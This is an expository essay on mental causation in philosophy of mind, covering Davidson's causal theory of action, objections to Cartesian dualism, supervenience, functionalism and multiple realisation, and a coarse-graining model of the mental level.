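# Mental causation as physical causation: naturalistic accounts of agency

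## What it means to say that mental causation is physical causation

Mental causation occurs when states of mind such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause bodily movements or further thoughts. For example, a man comes home, wants light, believes that the switch will turn it on, and flips the switch. The example comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which is included in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). If someone asks the man why he flipped the switch, he will say "because I wanted to turn on the light", and philosophers have written a good deal about what "because" means here.

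A naturalist holds that people and their minds belong wholly to the natural world. On this view, when a man moves his finger because of what he believes and wants, the cause is physical. The view has three parts. First, the man's belief and desire are physical states, or at least the physical facts fix them, so that they couldn't differ without some physical difference (supervenience). Second, his belief and desire cause his finger to move. Third, this causation is of the same kind as a rock's breaking a window. Someone could accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, they might think that the man's desire moves his finger but isn't physical, or that it is physical but doesn't move anything.

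Beliefs, desires and intentions are *intentional states*, a technical term meaning that they are about something, not that they are deliberate. A state's *content* is what it represents, for example that the switch works the lamp. The thesis concerns intentional states and leaves open how to account for the felt quality of experience, such as how a sprained ankle hurts. In *Why physics should care about the mind*, Ismael gives a reason for keeping the questions apart: if some aspect of experience cannot be described in terms of causes and effects, it makes no difference to how bodies move.

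The discussion also needs three older terms. A *substance* is a thing that has properties and could exist on its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* uses a pumpkin as an example and contrasts it with a friendly smile, which can't exist without a face. A *property* can belong to many substances, as the colour orange does to pumpkins and squashes. An *event*, in Davidson's usage, is an individual occurrence that happens once, at a particular time, like the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 or this man's flipping of this switch tonight.

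In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wanting light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although the two were the same action. So whether a reason explains an action depends on how we describe the action, but what caused the event does not depend on the description, and much of Davidson's case relies on this difference.

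### Each event, or each kind of event

The claim that the man's desire is physical can be about this particular desire or about desire in general. *Token identity* is the claim that each particular mental event is some physical event (a "token" is a particular instance). For example, the onset of his wish for light tonight might be a certain burst of activity in his brain. *Type identity* is the claim that each mental kind is a physical kind, so that wanting light is the same sort of neural activity in everyone who has ever wanted it.

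Type identity entails token identity, but not the reverse. Jaegwon Kim, whom Davidson quotes, observed that if pain is brain state B, then pain and B must always occur together; a single pain without B would refute the identity. Token identity does not require this correlation, since the man's wish tonight could be one pattern of firing and the same wish tomorrow another. It is therefore a safer claim but harder to support, because correlations between kinds of thought and kinds of brain state could not establish it on their own.

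According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), the dominant view now is that if the mind is a substance at all, it is a physical one, such as the brain. The entry treats this as a consequence of token identity. On that view, there is no special puzzle about how a brain event can raise an arm. But token identity does not by itself settle whether tonight's event moved the man's finger because it was a wish for light or only because it was that burst of neural activity. Type identity would settle this, because being the wish and being the activity would then be the same property.

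### Having a reason and acting on it

None of this yet shows that the desire causes anything. In 1963 most philosophers of action thought that it did not, at least not in the way rocks break windows. Influenced by the later Wittgenstein, they held that giving someone's reason makes his action intelligible and that looking for its causes is a different task. *Reasons and Causes*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a volume published for the fiftieth anniversary of Davidson's paper, describes causalism, the view that reasons cause the actions they explain, as a minority position when the paper appeared. Davidson's paper did more than any other to change that.

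According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what he is doing is of that kind. "Pro attitude" is a deliberately broad term. It covers settled principles, a sense of duty and passing whims, and it does not require the agent to think the action worthwhile. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever believing, even as he gives in, that it is worth doing. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the *primary reason*. When a man flips a switch to turn on the light, his primary reason is that he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do so.

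Suppose he had also promised a neighbour to leave a light on, and that he remembers the promise and wants to keep it. He then has two primary reasons for flipping the switch, and either would make flipping it sensible. Yet he may flip it only because he wants to see where he is going. Davidson argues that this is the reason he acted on because it is the one that caused him to act. Justification cannot distinguish it from the other reason, since both justify the action.

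People can even be wrong about which of their reasons they acted on. Someone who poisons Charles may sincerely say that she did it to spare him pain, when she also wanted him out of the way and did it for that reason. If she can be mistaken about this, there is a fact about which reason moved her, in addition to the facts about which considerations favoured the act.

Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm. When we learn that he is approaching a turn and means to signal, we redescribe the arm-raising as signalling and so understand it. Davidson accepts the redescription but denies that it explains the action. The driver might know that he ought to signal and how to do it, yet raise his arm for another reason, perhaps to wave at a friend. Placing the reason and the action in the same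 pattern doesn't tell us how they are connected. We also often redescribe events by their causes, as when we identify an injury's cause by calling it a burn.

Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that the main argument for the causal view is that there is no real alternative, and Davidson says much the same himself. The argument is therefore a challenge to find another way to distinguish the reason a person acted on from a reason they merely had, and it holds only as long as nobody does. It also does not define acting for a reason. Davidson offers only necessary conditions, because a desire can also cause, by some freak route, the very movement that would satisfy it, without the person doing anything intentionally.

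### Logical ties and missing laws

The best-known objection of the period was that the man's wish to turn on the light is not a cause of his turning it on. According to this objection, a cause and its effect must be logically distinct, so that only experience can teach us that one leads to the other. But the wish and the action are connected in meaning, because we cannot say what the wish is without mentioning the action.

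Davidson replies that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causation holds between events. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B". The sentence "the cause of B caused B" is then true by virtue of meaning alone, but only because of how we described A, and A still caused B. In the man's case, the alleged logical connection is weak anyway. His wanting to turn on the light does not entail that he did, and "wanting to turn on the light" has no evident logical connection with "flipping the switch".

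The objector can strengthen the tie by proposing that wanting light just means being disposed to do whatever one believes will produce light. The want and the belief together would then entail flipping the switch, just as being water-soluble and sitting in water entails dissolving. Davidson concedes that such an explanation would tell us rather little, and that we would learn far more from the crystal structure that makes the substance dissolve. But a desire also shows itself in feelings, and in actions that it gives no reason for, so no single test defines it in the way one defines solubility. The reply seems right against the argument as its defenders put it. It leaves a conceptual link between reasons and actions in place, which Davidson is happy with, since that link sets explanation by reasons apart from other causal explanation.

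A more serious worry concerns laws. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré accepted that an ordinary causal claim implies a generalisation, but pointed out that "he did it because she threatened him" does not suggest that he would do it again in the same circumstances. If causes require laws and reasons do not, reasons are not causes. Davidson answers that a causal claim implies only that *some* law covers the two events, and that this law need not use the words of the claim. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody should look for a law relating events reported on page 5 to events reported on page 13. Likewise, the law covering the man's wish and the movement of his finger may be neurological, chemical or physical.

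That remark carries the argument from causes to physical causes. Davidson worked it out in 1970, in "Mental Events", from three premises:

- At least some mental events cause or are caused by physical events.
- Wherever one event causes another, a strict law, one without exceptions, covers them under some description.
- There are no strict laws by which to predict or explain events described as mental.

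It follows that the strict law covering the man's wish and his finger's movement must describe the wish in other terms. Davidson takes those terms to be physical, and he counts any event with a physical description as a physical event. He can therefore conclude that the wish is physical without finding a kind of brain state that matches that kind of wish.

This is token identity without type identity, and the argument for it depends on three premises. Davidson assumes the first two. For the third, he argues that we can ascribe a belief to someone only in light of that person's other beliefs and desires, and only by supposing that the person is largely consistent, a constraint that has no counterpart in physics. He admits that he cannot prove the third premise.

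### Those who disagree

Noncausalists deny that reasons explain by causing, and several have tried to answer Davidson's 1963 challenge. Mihnea Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, sets out the main replies. Carl Ginet holds, for free actions only, that an accompanying intention picks out the reason. The man acts for the sake of light if, as he flips the switch, he intends the flipping to satisfy his desire for light, and this intention need not have caused the flipping. Scott Sehon, like George Wilson before him, takes purpose as basic. On this view, the flipping was directed at getting light, and that fact does not depend on any facts about causes. Julia Tanney, in *Reasons as non-causal, context-placing explanations*, defends the older Wittgensteinian view that explaining an action means setting it in its context, not reporting causal relations between inner items.

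Capraru is a causalist, but he thinks that Ginet's reply succeeds. He also separates claims that Davidson ran together: that reasons cause the actions they explain, that causing an action is what *makes* a reason the one acted on, and that causation is part of the very concept of acting for a reason. Ginet's reply undercuts the argument for the other two claims, but the naturalist needs only the first. Capraru offers a new argument for it: people quite often do what they have reason to do, which is no surprise if reasons cause actions but looks like a staggering coincidence if they do not. Wilson treats it as a fundamental fact about agency that people without a goal in view would not act, but this restates the correlation without explaining it. Capraru claims only to have moved the burden of proof, which seems fair.

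Another of Sehon's arguments concerns the physical half of the thesis. According to the Notre Dame review, he reasons that mental states could cause behaviour only if they were identical with physical states, that non-physical mental states are possible, and that causalism therefore misdescribes our ordinary understanding of the mind. This counts against causalism as an account of what acting for a reason must be in every possible case. But someone who claims only that human reasons are in fact physical and cause human actions can accept that non-physical mental states are possible.

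Jennifer Hornsby's complaint is different, since she thinks that agency *is* causal. In *Causality and "the mental"*, Hornsby (2015) objects to treating agency as a relation between events. On her account, a woman who pushes a cart exercises a power on a thing that is liable to be pushed, but she does not cause her pushing of it. Hornsby intends this as an argument against physicalism. Yet she holds that mere objects exercise powers too, so a boulder flattening a barn and a cook flattening dough still have something causal in common. Her argument instead casts doubt on the event-based picture of causation that Davidson and most of his critics rely on.

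Eliminativists hold that beliefs and desires do not exist and so cannot cause anything. Jerry Fodor objected that we successfully predict what people will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and that this success would be hard to explain if the ascriptions described nothing real.

Epiphenomenalists accept that events in the man's brain produce his wish, but hold that the wish has no physical effects. Capraru's correlation is not the problem for them that it is for the noncausalist, because a common cause in the brain could produce both the wish and the movement of the finger. But they must give up the ordinary belief that the man's wanting light played any part in the light coming on.

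Substance dualists accept that a man's wish moves his finger but deny that the wish is physical. Descartes, the best known of them, held that the mind is a thing without size or location, distinct from the body but able to move it. Substance dualists must then explain how the mind does this, and what is left for it to do if every physical effect already has a sufficient physical cause, a principle known as the completeness of the physical.

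## Why a non-physical mind has trouble moving a body

Descartes believed that the mind has no size or location. Critics have given four arguments that such a mind could not move a body. They concern contact, the pairing of minds with bodies, the conservation of energy, and the completeness of the physical. In this debate, "soul" means such a mind and has no religious meaning.

### Contact

In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, who was twenty-four and living in exile in The Hague, wrote to ask Descartes how a soul that only thinks could set a body moving. Her argument, in Jonathan Bennett's modern English version of the *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017), runs roughly as follows:

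- How a thing moves depends only on how much something pushes it, on the manner of the push, and on the surface and shape of what pushes.
- Pushing requires contact, and only something that takes up space has a surface and a shape.
- The soul takes up no space and cannot touch anything.
- So the soul cannot move the body.

Descartes replied that people confuse the soul's power over the body with the power of one body over another. He compared the soul to weight, which many philosophers had thought of as a separate thing that moves a rock downwards without pressing on it like a hand. They found this easy to conceive, he said, because we all have a notion of something that moves a body without touching it. He thought they were wrong to apply this notion to rocks, because its proper use is to understand how the soul moves the body.

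Elisabeth was not satisfied with the comparison to weight. Descartes himself taught that weight does not work this way, and she could not see why a false theory of weight should persuade anyone that an immaterial thing can push a body. She wrote that she would find it easier to accept that the soul has matter and extension. Descartes answered that we learn how soul and body are united from ordinary life and the senses, not from meditation, and that the human mind cannot clearly conceive them as two things and as one thing at the same time. He came close to admitting that he had no explanation. He also proposed that the soul acts on the body at the pineal gland, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a mind without a location cannot be in the gland.

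Elisabeth's physics is out of date, since physicists now accept causes that do not push. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental causation sets out a more general version of her argument, in which every cause needs some link to its effect. The link might be contact, or something that passes from one to the other, as momentum passes between billiard balls. A soul and a body, as Descartes describes them, have no properties in common, so it is hard to see what could pass between them.

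The dualist's best reply is to deny that causes need a link to their effects. Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that one event causes another, roughly, when events of the first kind are regularly followed by events of the second. We see that matches light when people strike them, and we find no further link between the striking and the flame. Arms also regularly go up when people decide to raise them. A critic who demands a further link between soul and body would have to say what that link is in ordinary physical cases, so the reply seems to succeed.

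### Which soul moves which body

Hume's account does not help with the *pairing problem*, which Jaegwon Kim did most to develop. Suppose two exactly similar souls decide at the same moment to raise an arm, and two arms go up. Presumably each soul moved its own body, but what makes that body its own? The regularity "arms go up when souls decide to raise them" would hold just as well if each soul had moved the other's body. The problem is to explain what would make it true that a particular soul moved a particular arm, not how anyone could find out.

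If two identical balls break two identical windows, their paths determine which ball broke which window. Kim argues that something must pair a cause with its effect, that only position in space could do this for exactly similar things, and that souls have no position. He concludes that nothing pairs souls with bodies, so souls do not move bodies.

John Foster and Peter Unger reply that a soul could have a power directed at one particular body. Ordinary powers are general: a key that opens this lock would open any other lock made exactly the same way. A soul's power would be like that of a key that opens this lock and no perfect copy of it. It is not obvious that such a power could exist, because nothing about how the lock is made would explain why the key opens it but not its copies. The dualist can consistently say that nothing explains why a soul is paired with its body, but that pairing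 is the most important fact about the soul.

A dualist could also say that souls have locations. Janssen-Lauret, in *Elisabeth of Bohemia as a Naturalistic Dualist*, reads Elisabeth as tentatively suggesting that the soul might be extended. A soul inside a man's head would be paired with his body by its position, much as a ball is paired with the window in its path. The pairing problem therefore counts only against non-physical minds that are outside space, as Descartes took souls to be.

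### Conservation of energy

Leibniz objected to Descartes on the ground that a soul would upset the conservation laws, and many philosophers still make this objection. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, give a version of it that we can put as follows:

- If non-physical minds moved bodies, the amount of energy in the physical world would change.
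- The amount of energy in the physical world cannot change.
- So non-physical minds do not move bodies.

Dualists have usually denied that a mind would have to change the amount of energy. C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that a soul might only redistribute the energy already in the brain. In 1992 E. J. Lowe suggested that the mind might slightly alter a physical constant, such as the charge on the electron, inside the brain. Lowe later proposed that a mental event explains why many separate chains of neural events converge on one bodily movement, but does not act on any of those chains.

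In *Physical Determinability*, Gibb defends a model based on *double prevention*, in which one event stops another from stopping a third. Suppose someone presses a button that blows up a barrier protecting a vase from a flying rock. The rock then breaks the vase, although pressing the button didn't push the rock. Now suppose a neuron's firing is about to raise Kate's arm. Her desire to keep still would prevent this, but her stronger desire to flick some hair from her eye blocks the desire to keep still. Her arm goes up partly because she wants to flick the hair away, though that desire acted only on her other desire.

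Gibb admits that the desire to keep still would violate conservation if it ever stopped a neuron. She therefore supposes that it never does, because the brain events that lead to the movement always produce the stronger desire too. This is a serious weakness in her account, because Kate's arm would have gone up just the same if she had had neither desire. Her mind only keeps one of its own desires from stopping the movement.

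Cucu and Pitts think that most of these dualists have denied the wrong premise because they misunderstand the conservation law. In modern physics the law is local, meaning that the energy in any region changes only by the amount that flows across its boundary. The law is also conditional. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that energy is conserved if the laws of a system are the same at all times, and momentum if they are the same at all places. The converse is also true, so energy is not conserved where the laws change over time.

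Cucu and Pitts show this for Lowe's altered constants with a simple field, $\phi$, which has one value at each place $x$ and time $t$. A quantity $k$ stands for the constant that the mind alters. The energy density is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\dot{\phi}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi'^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}k\phi^2,$$

where the dot means the rate of change over time and the prime means the rate of change across space. The flow of energy is $-\phi'\dot{\phi}$. If energy were conserved, the rate of change of the density plus the net outflow would be zero at every point. Using the field's equation of motion, one finds that the sum is instead

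$$\tfrac{1}{2}\phi^2\,\frac{\partial k}{\partial t}.$$

This is zero when $k$ stays constant, but generally not when $k$ changes. A mind that briefly altered $k$ in someone's brain would therefore create or destroy energy there at that moment, while energy would still be conserved everywhere else.

Broad's redistribution proposal fails for a similar reason. A soul that acts only in one brain and during one lifetime makes some places and times special, whatever it does with the energy. Energy that vanished in one place and reappeared in another would also break the local conservation law in both places, even if the total stayed the same.

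If a soul acts on a brain, energy is not conserved there. The objection still fails, because the conservation law applies only where nothing breaks the symmetry. Anyone who assumes that energy is conserved in the brain has therefore already assumed that no soul acts on it. A dualist can accept that energy is conserved in machines such as refrigerators but hold that it is not quite conserved in people. Cucu and Pitts argue that a good objection has to come from studying brains, though Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, makes an exception for general relativity, which he thinks makes it harder for souls to act on bodies.

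Some dualists, such as W. D. Hart, instead try to conserve total energy by proposing a mental energy, which the soul gains when the brain loses energy and gives back when the soul acts. Cucu and Pitts ask what rate of change in a belief would offset the motion of a one-gram mass at two metres per second. Until someone can answer questions like that, the term "mental energy" doesn't identify a measurable quantity.

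### Completeness of the physical

The fourth argument starts from completeness rather than energy. Completeness does not rule out souls by itself, because an effect could have both a sufficient physical cause and a non-physical one. An effect is *overdetermined* when it has two separate causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. If two people independently shoot a man and both bullets reach him at the same moment, his death may be overdetermined. Such cases are rare coincidences. Overdetermination would be *systematic* if it happened as a rule, for example every time anyone acted.

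David Papineau uses these ideas in what philosophers call the causal argument for physicalism, the view that everything is physical or made up of what is physical:

- Mental events have physical effects.
- Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
- The physical effects of mental events are not systematically overdetermined.
- So mental events are not separate from the physical causes of those effects.

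Papineau's reasons for believing in completeness are historical, and he summarises them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007). In the early seventeenth century, mechanical philosophers held that matter changes its motion only when other matter hits it, which meant that a soul could not move a body. Newton's physics allowed forces of any kind, including ones that act without impact, and early Newtonians included mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism.

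In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists came to accept that the total of kinetic and potential energy is conserved. According to Papineau, this still permitted a mental force, as long as it stored and released energy according to strict laws. The phrase "nervous energy" is a relic of that idea. During the twentieth century, physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that required a force unique to living bodies. By the 1950s few scientists believed in special mental forces, and philosophers were beginning to publish arguments for physicalism.

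If Cucu and Pitts are right, the nineteenth-century step is weaker than Papineau supposes, because one cannot assume that energy is conserved in a brain that a soul may be acting on. Gibb adds that completeness does not follow even if energy is conserved and none of it is mental. One must also assume that a non-physical event could affect a body only by changing or redistributing the body's energy or momentum, and that it could not redistribute them without supplying some. Most of the support for completeness must therefore come from physiology.

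That support is a *no-gap argument*. Scientists have found the causes of a great many physical events, including events in nerve cells, without needing a mental cause in addition to the physical ones. Gaps remain in what they know, but past success makes it unlikely that a soul will fill them. The argument is inductive, and a dualist can resist it. Jeremy Butterfield points out that gains or losses of energy in the brain might be too small to measure. Cucu goes further and thinks there probably is a conspicuous gap in the physical causes of voluntary action. This is at least the right sort of reply, since neuroscientists could test it.

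Quantum mechanics does not obviously help the dualist. If some physical events happen by chance, one can restate completeness as the claim that earlier physical circumstances fix their chances. A soul that made any difference would have to change those chances.

Emergentists hold that new causal powers appear when matter is organised in complex ways, and they generally deny completeness. Some base this denial on our experience of acting, and others on science. Robin Hendry finds signs in chemistry of "downward causation", in which a whole affects its own parts. Even if Hendry is right about molecules, it doesn't follow that minds do anything similar. A naturalist could also count chemical causes as physical and make the same argument.

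Completeness may also be too weak to exclude every non-physical cause. *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics* argues that the usual formulations do not exclude emergent causes. Suppose that a brain event produces a non-physical decision, which then moves an arm. The earlier brain event is a sufficient physical cause of the movement, even though the decision also helped cause it. To exclude this possibility, the naturalist must claim that an unbroken chain of physical causes, with no non-physical step, leads to the movement. This stronger claim needs more evidence, and studies of nerve cells seem to be the right place to look for it.

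Lynne Rudder Baker, who is not a substance dualist, objects to completeness on different grounds. We constantly explain what people do by what they believe and want, and she thinks that if a metaphysical principle threatens these explanations, we should give up the principle. But Papineau's argument preserves these explanations, because its first premise is that mental events have physical effects. Completeness threatens that premise only if mental events are not physical.

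The dualist's remaining option is to accept overdetermination. Eugene Mills argues that a decision and a brain event could each be enough to raise an arm, so that either would have raised it without the other. Lowe adds that this would be no coincidence if minds and brains depend on each other systematically. But on Mills's view, if the decision occurred without its usual brain event, the arm would still go up, and its movement would have no sufficient physical cause. So a dualist who accepts completeness and takes this option must also hold that souls have the power to violate completeness but never use it. That isn't contradictory, but it is hard to see what evidence there could be for such a power.

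The completeness argument is the most influential today, partly because it also applies to people who do not believe in souls. A *property dualist* thinks that the man's wish for light is a brain event with a non-physical mental property as well as electrical and chemical ones. This avoids the pairing problem, since the brain is in one particular head. But if the event's physical properties are enough to make his finger move, then, unless the movement is overdetermined, his wish moves it only because of those properties, and the mental property contributes nothing. Kim argues that this is true even if mental properties depend entirely on physical ones, as long as the two are not identical.

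## How beliefs and desires can depend on physical states

Kim's argument allows that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones. The nature of this dependence partly determines whether the argument succeeds. Philosophers usually start from supervenience, a term Davidson brought into the philosophy of mind in "Mental Events", where he wrote that two events could not be alike in all physical respects yet differ in some mental respect. This claim can mean several things, depending on what we compare and how strongly we read "could not".

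### Weak, strong and global supervenience

A *possible world* is a complete way that things might have been. Let A be the properties that depend on others, such as mental properties, and let B be the properties they depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) distinguishes three relations:

- *Weak supervenience*: within any one possible world, things with the same B-properties have the same A-properties.
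- *Strong supervenience*: things with the same B-properties have the same A-properties, even if they are in different possible worlds.
- *Global supervenience*: possible worlds with the same overall pattern of B-properties have the same overall pattern of A-properties.

Banknotes show how weak, strong and global supervenience differ. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, points out that the shapes printed on a dollar bill depend only on the arrangement of its ink, whereas whether it is a real dollar also depends on who printed it and where. A third property, matching the design the Treasury has chosen, falls between these two. Let B be the physical properties of the note itself for weak and strong supervenience, and the physical properties of everything in the world for global supervenience. Suppose that the physical properties of everything in the world settle what the Treasury decides.

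| Property of the note | Weak | Strong | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its printed pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matching the official design | Yes | No | Yes |
| Being genuine | No | No | Yes |

Two physically identical banknotes have the same pattern, even if they are in different worlds. Within our world, they also either both match the official design or both don't, but a note that matches here would not match in a world where the Treasury had chosen another design. Whether a note is genuine does not supervene even weakly on its physical properties, because a genuine note and a perfect forgery can exist in the same world. But in a world physically identical to ours, including its printing presses, the same notes would be genuine.

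Weak supervenience is too weak for a naturalist. It requires physical duplicates to think alike only if they are in the same world, so it allows a world physically identical to ours in which nobody thinks anything. Davidson nevertheless said that he meant only weak supervenience. Kim had argued that strong supervenience would commit Davidson to strict laws linking the physical to the mental, and Davidson denied that there are such laws. He then has to explain why the requirement holds within a world but not between worlds.

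In *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong*, Mark Moyer argues that for many properties, weak supervenience cannot hold without strong supervenience. Suppose two physical duplicates in different worlds differ in a property that doesn't depend on their surroundings. There should then be a third world that contains a copy of each, and weak supervenience fails in that world.

Some mental properties seem to depend on a person's surroundings, and Moyer's argument does not cover these. Bennett notes that someone who sees a cup and someone who hallucinates one could have exactly the same brain activity, so whether an experience is a hallucination does not supervene on the brain. What a belief is about may also depend on the believer's surroundings and history. The physical base may therefore have to include surroundings and history, which is why physicalists have usually stated their view as a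 global supervenience claim.

If "the same overall pattern" only means that the two worlds contain the same mental lives, then a world physically identical to ours could be one in which Taylor Swift and the philosopher Peter Singer had swapped minds. *Strong global supervenience* rules this out by requiring that every way of pairing the things in two worlds that matches them physically also matches them mentally. Shagrir (2013) concludes in *Concepts of Supervenience Revisited* that this is the most useful of the available notions.

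### Why supervenience does not explain the dependence

Even a dualist can accept that the mental supervenes on the physical, if this means that the laws of nature rule out a mental difference without a physical one. So can an emergentist such as C. D. Broad, if those laws guarantee that the same arrangement of matter always has the same new properties. A *parallelist*, such as Leibniz, holds that mind and body never affect each other and that God has made them run in step. A parallelist can still accept supervenience if God always pairs the same bodily states with the same thoughts.

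Physicalists therefore make the stronger claim that a world physically just like ours could not differ mentally, even if it had different laws linking mind to matter. Saul Kripke illustrated this kind of claim by saying that once God had fixed the physical facts, she would have nothing more to do. The claim is incompatible with most forms of dualism, but an emergentist who thinks that the laws of nature could not have been different can accept it. Jessica Wilson and others argue that we cannot distinguish emergence from closer kinds of dependence by the strength of the necessity alone.

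One thing can supervene on another without depending on it. In an example of Bennett's, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of Sara's T-shirt, because the sum could not differ at all and so could not differ without a difference in the shirt. A circle's area and radius supervene on each other, but they cannot each depend on the other. If beliefs supervene on physical states, then beliefs cannot differ without a physical difference, but we still need to explain why.

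### Functionalism and multiple realisation

One account of this dependence, *functionalism*, defines a mental state by its causes and effects, much as we define a mousetrap by what it does to mice rather than what it is made of. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that leads people to believe they are in pain, to want it to stop, and to cry out or nurse the injured part. A desire for light might be the state that darkness tends to cause, that makes someone flip a switch if he believes it works the lamp, and that goes away when the light comes on.

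If this is right, physically different things could have the same mental state. Hilary Putnam used this possibility in 1967 against type identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, his argument was roughly as follows:

- Many different physical kinds of state can realise the same mental kind.
- If so, the mental kind is not identical to any one of those physical kinds.
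- So some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

Putnam's example was pain. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel it, but their nervous systems differ greatly, and he thought it very unlikely that the same physical and chemical state accompanies pain in all of them.

In 1974, Fodor extended the argument to psychology as a science. To derive a psychological law from physics, one would have to replace "pain" with a list of every physical state that can realise it, such as one state in people and another in octopuses. Fodor thought such a list was very unlikely to correspond to any natural kind in physics or appear in any physical law. He still accepted token identity, so his argument does not support dualism.

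David Lewis replied that identities can be relative to a kind of creature, so pain could be one state in humans and another in molluscs. Similarly, "the winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" do not conflict if they are about different weeks. Temperature is a textbook example of successful reduction, even though in a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, in a solid it is something slightly different, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Kim developed Lewis's reply into a theory of "local" reductions, one for each type of physical structure.

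Local reductions become less attractive as the structures they apply to become narrower. Terence Horgan suggested that one person's beliefs might have many realisers even at a single moment, and Ronald Endicott pointed out that different parts of a brain can take over the same task after an injury. But the extent of multiple realisation is an empirical question. John Bickle observes that neuroscientists routinely assume that different species share the same mechanisms, and Polger and Shapiro (2016) doubt that multiple realisation is general in the cognitive sciences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that memory probably has many realisers and that water does not.

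A naturalist does not need to decide whether each mental state has one kind of physical realiser or many. If each has only one, type identity is true and the dependence of mental states on physical states is easy to explain. If there are many, the naturalist has to explain what makes them all realisers of the same state.

### Realisation

According to functionalists, a physical state *realises* a mental state when it plays the causal role that defines that mental state. Suppose a pattern of firing in a man's brain arises when the room is dark and, together with other patterns, makes him reach for the light switch. If wanting light is just being in a state with causes and effects like these, then the man wants light. No further law is needed to connect the firing with the desire, just as no law is needed to connect a spring, a bar and a piece of cheese with the property of being a mousetrap.

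If mental states are defined by their causes and effects, we can explain the dependence on physical states that supervenience only states. Physical duplicates in the same surroundings, governed by the same physical laws, contain states with the same causes and effects, so they contain realisers of the same mental states. A parallelist cannot accept this explanation, because he thinks a wish causes no movement. An emergentist who thinks a wish has powers beyond those of the underlying neural firing cannot accept it either.

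The explanation works only for mental states that are defined by their causal roles. Putnam later gave up functionalism, partly because he came to think that systems in different computational states could share the same mental state. The explanation also does not establish that mental states are physical, because a causal role does not require a physical occupant. If Descartes had been right, a soul could have played the role of the man's wish. To show that a brain state plays that role, the naturalist needs the evidence for the completeness of the physical.

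Sydney Shoemaker proposed a different definition of realisation. Roughly, a property realises a mental property if it can cause everything the mental property can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on supervenience points out the odd consequence that any property would realise a property that causes nothing, because there would be no effects to match. Shoemaker's definition therefore does not suit epiphenomenal properties, though a naturalist who thinks that beliefs and desires have effects may not mind.

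### The mental level as a coarse-graining

We can describe realisation mathematically by sorting physical states into groups. *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) starts with the set $S$ of all physical states a system could be in. A coarse-graining is a function $\sigma$ that assigns each state in $S$ to one higher-level state. For example, it assigns many arrangements of water molecules to "liquid" and many others to "frozen". The higher level supervenes on the lower one because $\sigma$ never assigns the same physical state to two higher-level states. Multiple realisation is possible because $\sigma$ can assign many physical states to the same higher-level state.

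In *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*, List and Pivato (2015) suggest describing people in the same way. The lower level would consist of states of the brain and body, and the higher level of beliefs, desires and intentions. If what someone believes depends partly on their surroundings and history, then $\sigma$ has to group combined states of the person and the environment, and perhaps whole histories of both.

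Coarse-graining a system does not guarantee that the higher level has laws of its own. Suppose a system has four physical states, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. States $a$ and $b$ realise the mental state $M$, and $c$ and $d$ realise the mental state $N$. At each step, the system moves from either $a$ or $b$ to $N$ with probability 0.8, and otherwise stays in $M$. It moves from either $c$ or $d$ to $M$ with probability 0.6, and otherwise stays in $N$.

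Someone who knew only that the system was in $M$ could then predict its future as well as someone who knew that it was in $a$. Both would say that it will be in $N$ at the next step with probability 0.8. For the step after that, both would work out

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.48,$$

where the first product is for staying in $M$ and then moving to $N$, and the second is for moving to $N$ and then staying there. The $M$/$N$ level has its own transition law, and that law doesn't mention $a$, $b$, $c$ or $d$.

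If $b$ instead leads to $N$ with probability 0.5 and everything else stays the same, $M$ still supervenes on the physical states, because $a$ and $b$ still realise $M$ and nothing else. But the probability that $N$ follows $M$ now depends on the realiser. It is 0.8 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. If $c$ can lead into $M$ only through $a$, and $d$ only through $b$, then the probability also depends on how the system entered $M$.

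Mathematicians call the condition that the original system meets *lumpability*. For any two physical states $s$ and $s'$ in the same group, and for every group $G$, the total probability of moving into $G$ must be the same:

$$\sum_{u \in G} p(s \to u) = \sum_{u \in G} p(s' \to u).$$

In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) say that a higher level has its own dynamics if two procedures give the same answer. In the first, we let the physical system run for a step and then sort the result into groups. In the second, we sort first and then apply the higher-level law.

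When lumpability fails, averages can still be useful. If $a$ and $b$ are equally common among systems in $M$, then 65% of those systems will move to $N$. But in a population with nine $a$'s for every $b$, 77% will. Such an average is reliable only where the mix of realisers stays the same.

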